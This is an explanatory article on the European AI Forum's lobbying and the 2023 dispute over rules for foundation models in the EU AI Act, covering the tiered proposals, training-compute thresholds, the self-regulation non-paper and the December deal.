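# The European AI Forum and the 2023 dispute over foundation models in the EU AI Act

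## The European AI Forum and the draft rules for foundation models

The European AI Forum is a Brussels-based umbrella organisation of national AI associations. In 2023 it lobbied EU institutions over the disputed rules for developers of foundation models in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted by other firms to many tasks. The best-known examples are the language models behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for every such developer, and the governments of France, Germany and Italy later pressed for self-regulation. The Forum proposed its own scheme.

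The European Commission writes the proposal for an EU law of this kind. The Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, each adopt a position on it. Negotiators from the three institutions then hold closed meetings, called trilogues, to agree on one text. The country that holds the Council's rotating six-month presidency negotiates for the governments. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023.

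### An umbrella of national associations

The Forum began as a conference. According to openresearch.amsterdam's *European AI Forum*, the Croatian, French and German associations founded it in June 2020, on the last day of Croatia's Council presidency, and planned to hold a conference towards the end of each presidency. It grew into a network that wanted startups to have a say in AI regulation. KI Bundesverband, in *European AI Forum*, calls itself the initiator, but the Netherlands AI Coalition describes itself as one of several. b2match's *European AI Forum*, a profile on a networking site, gives the founding year as 2023, which is probably when the network became a legal entity as an international non-profit association.

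The European AI Forum's president in 2023 was Daniel Abbou, who had been managing director of the German association, KI Bundesverband, at the end of 2022. Jeannette Gorzala and Marloes Pomp were vice presidents, and Pomp also chaired a working group at the Netherlands AI Coalition. The forum's December 2023 press statement, *EAIF welcomes Landmark Agreement on AI Act*, lists nine member associations: CroAI (Croatia), Hub France IA, KI Bundesverband, AI4SI (Slovenia), AI Austria, AI Cluster Bulgaria, the Netherlands AI Coalition, the Digital Poland Foundation and the Artificial Intelligence Association of Lithuania.

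In the same statement, the Forum said it represented more than 2,000 AI entrepreneurs. This should not be read as a count of startups, because the Netherlands AI Coalition uses the same figure for a membership that includes large companies, other organisations and individual experts. The associations also differ in kind. In appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), KI Bundesverband describes itself as a network of more than 400 AI companies, AI Austria as a think tank, and the Netherlands AI Coalition as a public-private partnership that includes the Dutch government.

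The Forum's funders are harder to identify. Neither the December 2023 statement nor the Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) names any, though the newsletter gives the Forum's number in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobby organisations.

### A law about uses

The Forum dates its work on the Act to April 2021, when it held a round table with Kilian Gross of the Commission one week after the proposal came out. The Commission had designed the law around uses of AI. The law would ban a few uses, put strict requirements on a "high-risk" group, require some transparency in cases such as chatbots, and leave the rest nearly unregulated. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a system is high-risk under the final Act if it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, or if its use falls in a listed area such as education, employment,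 law enforcement or critical infrastructure.

Most duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and test for accuracy and security. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

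All of this depends on the system's intended purpose, and a foundation model has no single purpose. The same language model can summarise a novel for a reader or sort job applications for an employer. Only the second use is high-risk, and the model's developer may not know about either. The firm that builds the applicant-sorting tool is a downstream provider, meaning that it puts someone else's model into its own system. Under the 2021 proposal, that firm carried the high-risk duties, while the model's developer only had to cooperate "as appropriate".

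Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, explains why this once looked sufficient. The Commission had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers, and assumed that a system provider would get the information it needed from its suppliers. That assumption is reasonable when a firm orders a component for a known job, but much weaker when a small company rents access to a model that it did not commission and whose training data it cannot inspect.

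### The Council's text and the 2022 survey

The Council changed its position on these models repeatedly. In November 2021, under Slovenia's presidency, its draft explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. In 2022, the French presidency added a separate title for general-purpose AI and extended some high-risk duties to systems that could end up in high-risk uses. The Czech presidency kept that extension in the position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, but left the details to an implementing act, secondary law that the Commission would write later. Kutterer reads this as a way to avoid a clash between member states whose views were diverging. Providers could also escape the duties by excluding high-risk uses in their terms.

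Industry still disliked the extension. Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023) reported a speech to the Forum that December in which Maria Staszkiewicz, president of the European Digital Finance Association, said that it defied the Act's risk-based logic. This was too strong, because the Council's duties still depended on high-risk use. She also feared that European firms would lose access to general-purpose AI for high-risk work. That worry was better founded, because a provider that used the exit would cut off that access.

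At the same event, Till Klein of appliedAI, a Munich initiative for applied AI, presented the survey that the Forum later described as the first pan-European study of the Act's impact. appliedAI initiated the survey. The Forum supported it but did not run it, and national associations, most of them Forum members, helped distribute it. Between mid-October and mid-November 2022, 113 startups and other AI developers in six countries answered, and 15 venture capital firms filled in a separate questionnaire.

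A third of the startups classed their main product as high-risk and another 15% were unsure, so appliedAI gave a headline range of 33% to 50%. Some 45% considered their system general-purpose. About half expected the Act to slow their AI development. Of the investors, 73% (about eleven firms) thought it would make European AI startups less competitive. In its summary, appliedAI reports that 16% of startups were thinking of leaving the EU or giving up AI, but the body of the report gives that share as about 12%, and 16% as the share that expected to benefit.

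These numbers are more useful as a record of what worried startups than as a forecast. appliedAI itself said that it could not tell how well the respondents understood the Act, and that estimates of the number of European AI startups ran as high as 1,600. The firms classified themselves and heard of the survey from associations whose leaders signed a foreword calling the debate on regulation imbalanced. The comparison with the Commission's 5% to 15% is also inexact, because the Commission estimated a share of all AI applications, not of startups' main products.

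Even so, the survey was at least partly right about the direction. The appliedAI Institute for Europe later classified 559 German startups under the final law, using a language model and then legal reviewers, and put 25.4% of them in the high-risk class. It classified each firm by its riskiest product.

The 45% figure matters most for the dispute over foundation models, but it is easy to misread because "general-purpose" in the Council's text covered systems for tasks such as speech recognition, image recognition and pattern detection. A startup could tick that box without having trained anything like a foundation model, and most of the startups that ticked it probably had not trained one.

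Not every investor objected. Herman Kienhuis of the venture capital fund Curiosity told Science|Business that compliance could be a selling point for high-risk products.

### Article 28b

OpenAI released ChatGPT only days before the Council adopted its position, and by January 2023 the chatbot had more than 100 million users. The Parliament was still working on its own position, so it could respond. It adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

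The amendments dealt with the model itself, before anyone had chosen a use for it. They defined a foundation model by three features: training on broad data at scale, a design for generality of output, and adaptability to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A new Article 28b then set duties for its provider, which applied whether the provider sold the model alone, built it into a product, offered it as a service or released it as open source. As CMS's *AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, and Kutterer set them out, the provider had to:

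- identify and reduce the risks that it could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights or to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets under proper data governance, with checks for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, correctability, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life;
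- follow standards for cutting energy and resource use;
- write technical documentation and instructions for use, and keep them for ten years;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images or other content, had three more duties. They had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system. They had to train and, where appropriate, design the model to guard against output that breaks EU law, in line with the accepted state of the art. And they had to publish a detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

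The Parliament gave its reasons in recital 60g, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. It said that foundation models were becoming more important in the chain from model to finished product, that a lack of control over them could have serious effects, and that the legal position of their providers was unclear. It denied that it was treating all foundation models as high-risk and said the duties were meant to help the Act achieve its aims. The definition of a foundation model excluded simpler multi-purpose systems that could not be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

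In this reasoning, startups are mostly customers. The neighbouring Article 28a would have voided unfair contract terms that a stronger supplier imposed on a startup or other small firm, such as a clause excluding liability for gross negligence. A startup that built on a large American model therefore stood to gain from the Parliament's text, but one that trained its own foundation model faced the whole list above, whatever its size. Kutterer adds that the Parliament had put the rules for foundation models under the title on high-risk uses, although they did not depend on use, and that this led to inconsistencies.

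### The Spanish presidency's three tiers

The first three trilogues, in June, July and early October 2023, settled mainly the less controversial parts of the Act. For the fourth, on 24 October, the Spanish presidency needed a compromise on foundation models that both the Parliament and the governments could accept. On 17 October it sent the governments a note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The note described a possible compromise in what the presidency called "landing zones", which had no legal wording yet, and asked for early feedback.

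The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the clearest short account of the plan. The first tier would cover all foundation models. Providers would have to document each model and its training, evaluate it against benchmarks, and record the results of internal red-teaming, in which a developer's own staff try to make the model fail or cause harm. The second tier would add requirements for "very capable" foundation models, including red-teaming by outside testers vetted by the authorities. The third tier would cover general-purpose AI systems in wide use, measured by their number of registered business or retail users.

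The presidency wanted to pick out the very capable models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It is easily confused with FLOPS, operations per second, which is the speed of a computer; the Forum's statement and a footnote in Kutterer's paper both make this slip. The two are related in a simple way:

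training compute (FLOP) = sustained speed (FLOPS) × training time in seconds

A cluster of chips that sustains 10^18 operations per second for 10^7 seconds, just under four months, has performed 10^25 operations.

Compute appeals to legislators because developers can calculate it before anyone uses the model. But it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. According to Kutterer, the thresholds discussed in the trilogues ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a 100,000-fold difference. Kutterer also notes that smaller models with more and better training data were already beating larger ones, so any fixed threshold loses its meaning over time.

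User numbers instead measure how far a problem would spread. A system could be in the third tier because of its reach while the model inside it was in the second because of its compute. In a paper that October, Google (2023) called for dropping the tier for "general purpose systems at scale" because it overlapped with the rules for very capable models and with other parts of the Act.

The phrase "tiered approach" has been used for both the Parliament's scheme and the Spanish one, though they worked differently. The Parliament's Article 28b applied the full set of duties to every foundation model and added more for models that generated content. The Spanish plan placed light duties on all models and heavier ones on some, depending on compute or users. A small European developer with a modest model would have faced seven duties under the Parliament's scheme and, most likely, only documentation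 and testing under the Spanish one. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, expected in its commentary *AI Act at risk* (2023) that the stricter duties in a tiered law would fall mainly on the leading providers, most of them from outside Europe.

The Spanish presidency's tiered approach briefly seemed to have won. Negotiators made progress on foundation models on 24 October and set the next round for 6 December, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. According to Taylor Wessing, the Parliament gave up its demand for uniform rules, and the presidency presented a tiered draft on 5 November. The Forum and three companies had already published their objections to the three tiers on the day of the October trilogue. By mid-November, France and Germany were among several member states that opposed the presidency's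 approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

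## What the Forum and its members asked for

The European AI Forum and its German member, KI Bundesverband, wanted different changes to the rules for foundation models. The Forum proposed binding duties for every model developer, with heavier duties for those that did not publish their models. The German association wanted the law to focus on applications and put only a limited set of duties on model developers. Daniel Abbou, the Forum's president, was still the association's managing director in July 2023, but the association's statements did not commit the Forum.

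### The German association in July

KI Bundesverband (the German AI Association) finished its paper on the trilogues, *Towards the finish line* (2023), two weeks after the Parliament adopted its amendments. The paper rejects both the Council's text and the Parliament's. The association argued that both texts singled out one branch of AI, although the Act was supposed to be technology-neutral, and that the Parliament had abandoned the focus on risky uses. It was right to point out that the Commission's impact assessment had not covered foundation models, so the cost of the new duties was unknown. It was less accurate about the Council's text, which it described as classing all general-purpose AI as high-risk, although the duties in that text depended on high-risk use.

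The paper includes statements from member companies. Jonas Andrulis, chief executive of the Heidelberg large language model developer Aleph Alpha, objected to the Parliament's Article 28b, which would have put duties on every foundation model provider. He called it "an inappropriate upstream shift of responsibility". He argued that a developer cannot reduce risks, assess bias in its data or prevent unlawful output without knowing what its customers will use the model for. He added that energy use depends on the customers' infrastructure and that differences in copyright law around the world make compliance almost impossible.

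Andrulis was right that some risks depend on use, but a developer knows its own training data, and Article 28b covered only risks the developer could foresee. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, gave an example in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, a commentary published during the negotiations. OpenAI knew that more than 60% of websites are in English, so it could foresee a language bias in GPT-4 before any customer used the model. The point about energy is also only partly right, because the developer decides where and how to train the model.

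Sina Youn of super.ai, whose software extracts information from documents such as invoices, partly with OpenAI's GPT-4, feared that the company would depend on OpenAI meeting its duties on time. Youn also asked whether super.ai could keep using the model if it suspected that OpenAI had not met them, and who would be liable. Youn saw this as a reason to worry about the Act, but it is at least as much a reason to put binding duties on OpenAI, because without them super.ai would know even less about the model in its product.

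The German AI Association did not ask for an unregulated market. Its outline for developers included:

- reasonable requirements for transparency and data governance;
- standard tests of a model's behaviour on critical issues, which a certification authority would design and supervise;
- documentation for the authorities on request, for example about data sources and safety measures;
- disclaimers;
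- documented cybersecurity tests that follow EU standards.

Firms that built on foundation models would have high-risk duties only if they deliberately chose a high-risk use, and they would have to tell end users about a model's limits. The association also wanted to protect people who write free, open-source components from liability for other firms' commercial use of their work. But the outline did not explicitly require developers to give documentation to firms such as super.ai.

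### Open and closed models

On 24 October, the day of the fourth trilogue, the European AI Forum responded to the Spanish presidency's three tiers in a joint statement with Aleph Alpha, the translation company Lengoo and the model developer Nyonic. The four organisations wrote that they were "not opposed to a multi-tiered approach", but they objected to separating the tiers by training compute and to the vagueness of the duties. The presidency had not yet explained how developers should document and test their models, how outside testing would work or how the law would protect trade secrets.

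The Forum wanted to sort models by how much their developers published. Every developer, whatever the size of its model, would have three duties:

- It would document the model, its known risks and its training. The file would cover the choice and collection of data, the people who helped to adjust the model through human feedback, the results of evaluations and the environmental impact. It would also contain what another team would need to repeat the training, including the code, the settings and the measurements that the developer took along the way.
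- It would red-team the model internally. The AI Office, the planned EU authority for these models, would work out a method with stakeholders.
- It would cooperate with the authority and disclose information after an alert, with safeguards for intellectual property and business secrets.

A developer could then publish the model, the documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use for downstream providers. The model would count as open, and the developer would have no further duties.

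All other models would count as closed. Before putting a closed model on the market, the developer would have to submit it to regular red-teaming by outside testers whom the AI Office had vetted, and send the Office the results. It would also need a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones. After release, the Office would organise regular checks by independent auditors. The developer would still have to tell downstream firms about the model, its risks and how to use it responsibly.

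Under this scheme, a public authority would approve the testers, see their results and organise the audits, so it was far from self-regulation. It also went further than Aleph Alpha's position in July, when Andrulis said that developers could not reduce risks without knowing the intended use. His company now supported requiring developers of closed models to reduce risks without that knowledge.

The scheme would probably have burdened a small company with a closed model more than the Spanish plan's first tier. This fits badly with the Forum's complaint, in the same statement, about bureaucracy and operating costs. The scheme makes more sense as a way to reward publication and put pressure on the large developers of closed models. The Forum also criticised the Spanish tiers for departing from the Act's focus on particular uses, but its own scheme did the same, since whether a model is open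 doesn't depend on how it is used.

The Forum's proposed exemption for open models could have allowed the "open-washing" that the Forum itself complained of. Developers would publish their material "subject to issues of intellectual property rights and maintaining business secrets", so a company might withhold its training data as a secret and still claim the exemption.

A more serious problem is that publishing a model does not make it safe. Openness helps outside researchers examine a model, but it also helps people who want to misuse it. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns using open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Consumer-grade hardware was enough for nearly all of them. These estimates do not show that models of this size would succeed at each task. Still,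 the Forum would have exempted such models from outside testing and audits if their developers published the required material.

Bruegel proposed a more cautious version of the same idea, with full duties only for systemically important models and lighter testing for the rest. Possible criteria included openness to outside review, computing resources, data sources, investment and, after release, downloads or revenue.

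### Training compute as a measure

The Forum's main argument against the Spanish plan was that training compute did not correlate with a model's capabilities, except that the model might be large, and that compute had "no impact on the potential risk it poses".

The statement gave the measure in FLOPS, a computer's speed, instead of FLOP, a count of operations. It also said that the number was "generally related to CPU usage, not GPU usage". But developers train large models mainly on GPUs and similar specialised chips, which can perform many operations at once, and an operation counts the same whichever chip performs it.

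A common approximation for language models is:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, this gives:

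6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

A cluster that sustains 10^18 FLOPS would finish this training in just under ten days. A cluster with a tenth of that speed would take about 97 days but use the same training compute, so a threshold in FLOPS would make no sense.

Until the negotiators settled on a threshold, a company could hardly tell which tier it would be in. The model in the example is 840 times above the lowest threshold they discussed and about 120 times below the highest. It has about a twelfth of the 10^25 FLOP that the final Act uses as its threshold.

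The Forum was wrong about capability. Studies of scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with compute, went back to at least 2020. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After adjusting for developer and release period, it found that a tenfold increase in compute more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a score of 40% to nearly 60%. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests, also reports that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute.

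Compute is much less informative about models below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that it explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Even among models from the same company, after allowing for release dates, some used their compute about 41 times as efficiently as others. A difference that large can put two equally capable models on opposite sides of a threshold. A compute threshold can therefore identify the most advanced models of its time reasonably well, but it is a poor way to rank the many smaller ones.

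*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the link between compute and risk is weaker still, because a capable model with good safeguards may do less harm than a weaker one in the wrong hands. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute to select models for closer scrutiny, but not using it alone to decide which safeguards a developer needs. The Spanish plan to send very capable models to outside testers was close to the recommended use.

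The relationship between training compute and capability has also changed since 2023. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, still calls training compute the best measure available before release, partly because outsiders can check it. But it says this link has weakened, partly because newer models gain from extra computation while they answer a question. The legal thresholds do not count this extra computation. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training may need only 10^24 if the model uses enough of it.

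Small models have also improved. Puri found that the model size needed to reach one benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. Developers can add abilities to an existing model by fine-tuning it, which usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

The Forum was right to warn that a compute threshold would need constant updating and that developers could get around it. CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, later made a similar criticism of the final Act (CERRE, 2025). But the Forum overstated its case when it wrote that compute had no bearing on risk. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm.

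### Developers and deployers

On 30 November, six days before the last trilogue was due to begin, the German AI Association (2023) responded to a proposal by France, Germany and Italy for "mandatory self-regulation" of model developers. It agreed with the three governments on the main question, that the Act should regulate high-risk applications rather than models. It was more hostile to tiers than the Forum had been in October, arguing that no criteria were clear and durable enough to identify a group of models with systemic risk.

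Its members that developed models were also worried about new copyright rules. The association thought existing law was enough, in particular the text and data mining exception in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Bruegel disagreed, because the exception had not settled in practice whether developers could train on protected works or when they had to pay.

But the association supported the part of a Commission compromise that gave model providers duties towards downstream providers, and it asked for a "clearly specified and defined list of minimum requirements" for a defined group of developers. The list was clearly meant to include documentation and transparency for downstream firms, but the association did not supply it or say what else it would accept. This made the request less useful to negotiators, who had a week left.

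The association was trying to represent both companies that develop AI models and companies that build products on them, and their interests differed. For example, a startup that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model must show that the tool is accurate and that it has dealt with bias, because the tool is high-risk. If the model's developer provides no test results or information about the training data, the startup has to run expensive tests itself and may be unable to answer some questions at all. It could also be liable for harm caused by a flaw in the model. Requiring the developer to provide this information would protect the startup, but the developer would have to pay for the documentation and might reveal trade secrets in it.

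The German AI Association acknowledged that deployers were in the majority and were often small or medium-sized firms. It used "deployers" both for firms that build products on a model and for firms that only use one. It also made a good argument that weak documentation would hurt European model developers. Customers who could not judge the legal risk would buy less, or would choose a large supplier that could afford to promise to protect them from legal claims. Small developers cannot easily make that promise, but they can document their models.

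*Generative AI in the European Startup Landscape 2024* (Hutchinson, Goll and Mügge, 2024) reports on a survey answered by 95 generative AI startups between 23 October and 17 November 2023. Nearly all were in Germany, Sweden, France and the Netherlands, and they were not necessarily members of the Forum or its associations. Of the 95, 62.9% were building applications on existing foundation models, while 31% said they were developing foundation models.

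The 31% probably overstates the share that trained large models from scratch, because the survey also counted firms that adapted existing models to a particular industry. The median private funding was about €550,000, and one startup said training was "way too expensive for us". Some companies were on both sides of the conflict. In the survey, 7.7% built both foundation models and applications, and another 15.4% built both as well as development tools.

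The Forum's October scheme took more account of downstream firms than the German association's July outline had. Under the scheme, these firms would receive documentation for both open and closed models. But the Forum did not address liability, which the German association considered critical for high-risk applications.

The French member, Hub France IA, had raised similar questions before the Parliament wrote Article 28b. Its *Position paper on general approach of the proposed Artificial intelligence Act* (2023), from February of that year, argues that duties on the developers of pre-trained models do not reflect technical reality. Several people or companies may have contributed to such a model, especially if it is open source, and they cannot foresee every use. The association asked for duties that varied with the provider's situation, to avoid burdening startups. Its contributors included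 large organisations such as the postal group La Poste and the railway company SNCF, which were more likely to use foundation models than to develop them.

Hub France IA's *Intelligence Artificielle Générative* (2024) called for applying the Act gradually to generative AI providers and giving suppliers and customers practical help with compliance. It also called for requiring the large cloud companies to make their models available outside their own clouds.

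Hub France IA, CroAI, AI Austria and AI Cluster Bulgaria are not known to have issued separate statements on the autumn 2023 dispute. They may have agreed with the Forum's October scheme or left the matter to the Forum, so the German association's support for the three governments is not evidence of what the other members wanted.

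## Self-regulation or binding rules: the November dispute and the December deal

The proposal that the German association partly supported came a week after the negotiations broke down. On 10 November 2023, the Parliament's team met the Spanish presidency for technical talks on foundation models. Several governments, including France and Germany, wanted the presidency to withdraw the planned rules, and the Parliament's team walked out. The news service Table.Media (2023) reported that the team left because the presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate.

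The breakdown probably happened on 10 November, the date given by IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals. The next week Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that the Parliament's team had left the room "last Friday". The law firm Taylor Wessing dates the breakdown to 9 November. The Council of the European Union (2023) recorded that the presidency began a round of consultations with the governments that day, so the firm seems to have merged a meeting of the governments with the next day's walkout.

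The presidency's plan had become more demanding since October. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a proposal of 7 November that would have made the Commission the sole enforcer of certain duties of model developers and let it demand access to their models. According to Taylor Wessing, developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess systemic risks and accept audits.

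France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to block the law in the Council. The Council needs the support of governments representing 65% of the EU's population to pass such a law, and a group that blocks it must include at least four countries. These three had about 47% of the population.

### The non-paper of 18 November

Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a non-paper (an informal document without legal status). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, the products that people use. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that, under this approach, the law would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

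For the models, the governments opposed "un-tested norms" and any two-tier approach. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", based partly on principles that the G7 countries had agreed on. It would have worked as follows:

- Every developer of a foundation model would publish a model card, a document on how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments' examples of its contents were the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of bias studies and red-teaming for security.
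- A governance body could help to write guidelines and check the model cards.
- Companies could report breaches of the code to this body, which would make suspected violations public where this served transparency.
- Nobody would face sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem, the EU could create sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment.

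The model card was the only part the governments explicitly called mandatory. A developer would have had to describe its model but not meet any particular safety standard. The later sanctions would also have concerned transparency, so a developer that honestly described a dangerous model would have faced little risk of being sanctioned.

### The case for regulating uses

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the Paris model developer Mistral AI, had publicly argued for regulating uses before the non-paper appeared. At a conference that autumn, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he compared Mistral's models to a programming language and said that the developers of applications should make them safe. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted in November, Mensch wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He argued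 that although people can write malware in C, the law bans the malware and not the language.

Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha had made much the same point in July. The argument is strongest for harms that depend on context, because no single standard of accuracy suits every use. There was also a good case for caution, because the cost of the new duties was still unknown, the methods for testing foundation models were immature, and the negotiators were writing the rules in a few weeks. It is also easier to extend a code of conduct than to amend an EU law.

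The other argument was about competition. IAPP reported that Mistral and similar companies feared the Act would "kill" European AI startups. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a co-founder of Mistral, had signed an open letter on 30 June 2023 with executives of about 150 companies, including Siemens, Renault and Airbus. They wrote that the Parliament's version would impose disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks on developers of foundation models, and could drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to a specialist body. The letter is better evidence of unease in European industry than of what startups wanted, because many signatories ran large companies that were more likely to buy foundation models than to develop them.

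The argument about competition was also stronger against the Parliament's Article 28b, which treated all developers alike, than against the tiers that the three governments were now rejecting. Mistral's first model had about 7 billion parameters. Even if the company had trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the approximation in the previous section gives:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than a twentieth of the threshold that the negotiators eventually chose, so Mistral would have started in the lower tier, though it did not plan to stay there. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, cites estimates that put its later model Mistral Large above the threshold by August 2024.

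### The case for binding rules

The Parliament's negotiators rejected the non-paper. Voss wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". This was a good reply to the governments, since they wanted much of the same information from developers. The two sides disagreed mainly over whether anyone could force a developer to provide it.

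The strongest argument for duties on developers was that some faults start in the model, where the developer's customers can't fix them. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter sent to the Parliament's negotiators in August, accepted that some risks depend on use, but argued that the original developers were best placed to deal with other risks, or were the only ones who could. If a language model has learned to rate applicants with foreign names lower, a startup that builds a recruitment tool on it can test for this and try to correct the results. But the startup can't retrain the model, and it has to test again whenever the developer releases a new version.

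Mensch's comparison with C also fails on this point. C does what its published specification says, and a programmer who writes malware in it has to supply the harmful part, whereas a language model has abilities and biases that its developer may discover only by testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) added that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, which makes the models products in their own right.

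Mozilla also objected to the disclaimer loophole in the Council's 2022 text, but it did not defend everything in the Parliament's version. It wanted proportionate duties for open-source developers, and it warned that benchmarks go out of date quickly, cover only some of the risks and often come from the developers themselves.

Self-regulation could have been expensive for small companies too. Bareis (2023) argued in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* that the non-paper shifted the costs of compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to thousands of downstream users, public agencies and small firms. Bareis also asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. The question was slightly unfair to the three governments, which had proposed a body that could check model cards and had left room for sanctions later. But for an unspecified period before any sanctions,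 a developer that ignored the code would have risked only bad publicity.

Bareis reports that on 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as "a historic failure". The day before, the Parliament's negotiators had said they could accept codes of conduct alongside some binding duties, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. All developers would have to give technical information to the firms that built on their models. Models with systemic risks would also face binding rules on evaluation, testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact. The presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

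### The compromise drafts

The Commission had tried to reach a compromise with a draft on 19 November. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which meant much the same thing. Taylor Wessing reports that the draft kept two tiers, required model cards, and initially measured systemic risk by computing power. Developers could follow codes of practice to show that they complied, but the draft did not mention sanctions.

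The Spanish presidency of the Council of the European Union went further in its text of 28 November than in its reply to the Parliament the day before. The draft listed binding duties for all general-purpose models and left the maximum fine blank. A developer could comply through an approved code of practice or by other adequate means, including self-regulatory schemes. The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP, and a significant impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. It did not make clear whether a model had to meet one or both thresholds to count as a systemic risk.

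The choice of 10^26 FLOP mattered because, by public estimates, no model on the market had used that much compute. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach 10^25 after about 24 trillion training tokens, but 10^26 only after about 240 trillion.

The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December and ran for 22 hours before the first break. During that session the negotiators worked from *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a text that was circulating among them by the morning of 7 December. It differed from the November draft in four main ways:

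- The compute threshold fell to 10^25 FLOP.
- The number of business users no longer put a model in the upper tier automatically.
- Only developers in the upper tier had to evaluate their models by standardised methods, and they now had to carry out adversarial testing as well.
- Open-source models below the upper tier were exempt from most duties.

The negotiators settled the rules for models in this first session and reached agreement on the whole Act shortly before midnight on 8 December. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". This was true of the main dispute, since the duties were binding and the codes only helped developers to meet them, but less true of what the duties required. Article 28b would have required every developer to reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of its data and register its model, whereas under the deal most developers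 mainly had to provide information. The Council of the European Union later described the threshold of 10^25 as higher than the Parliament had wanted and lower than the governments' 10^26.

### Approval by the governments

The deal still needed the governments' formal approval, and some were unhappy with it. Days after the agreement, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Genna (2024) writes in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* that some governments discussed reopening the negotiations.

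They did not find enough support. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. France attached conditions about how the EU would apply it, but these did not change the wording. It asked for room to develop competitive models and for a balance between transparency and trade secrets. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

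### Duties for all general-purpose models

The final Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many downstream systems. Under Article 53, its provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, which can ask to see it. Annex XI lists the contents, including the model's design, training data, compute and energy use;
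- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

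Article 54 adds that a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

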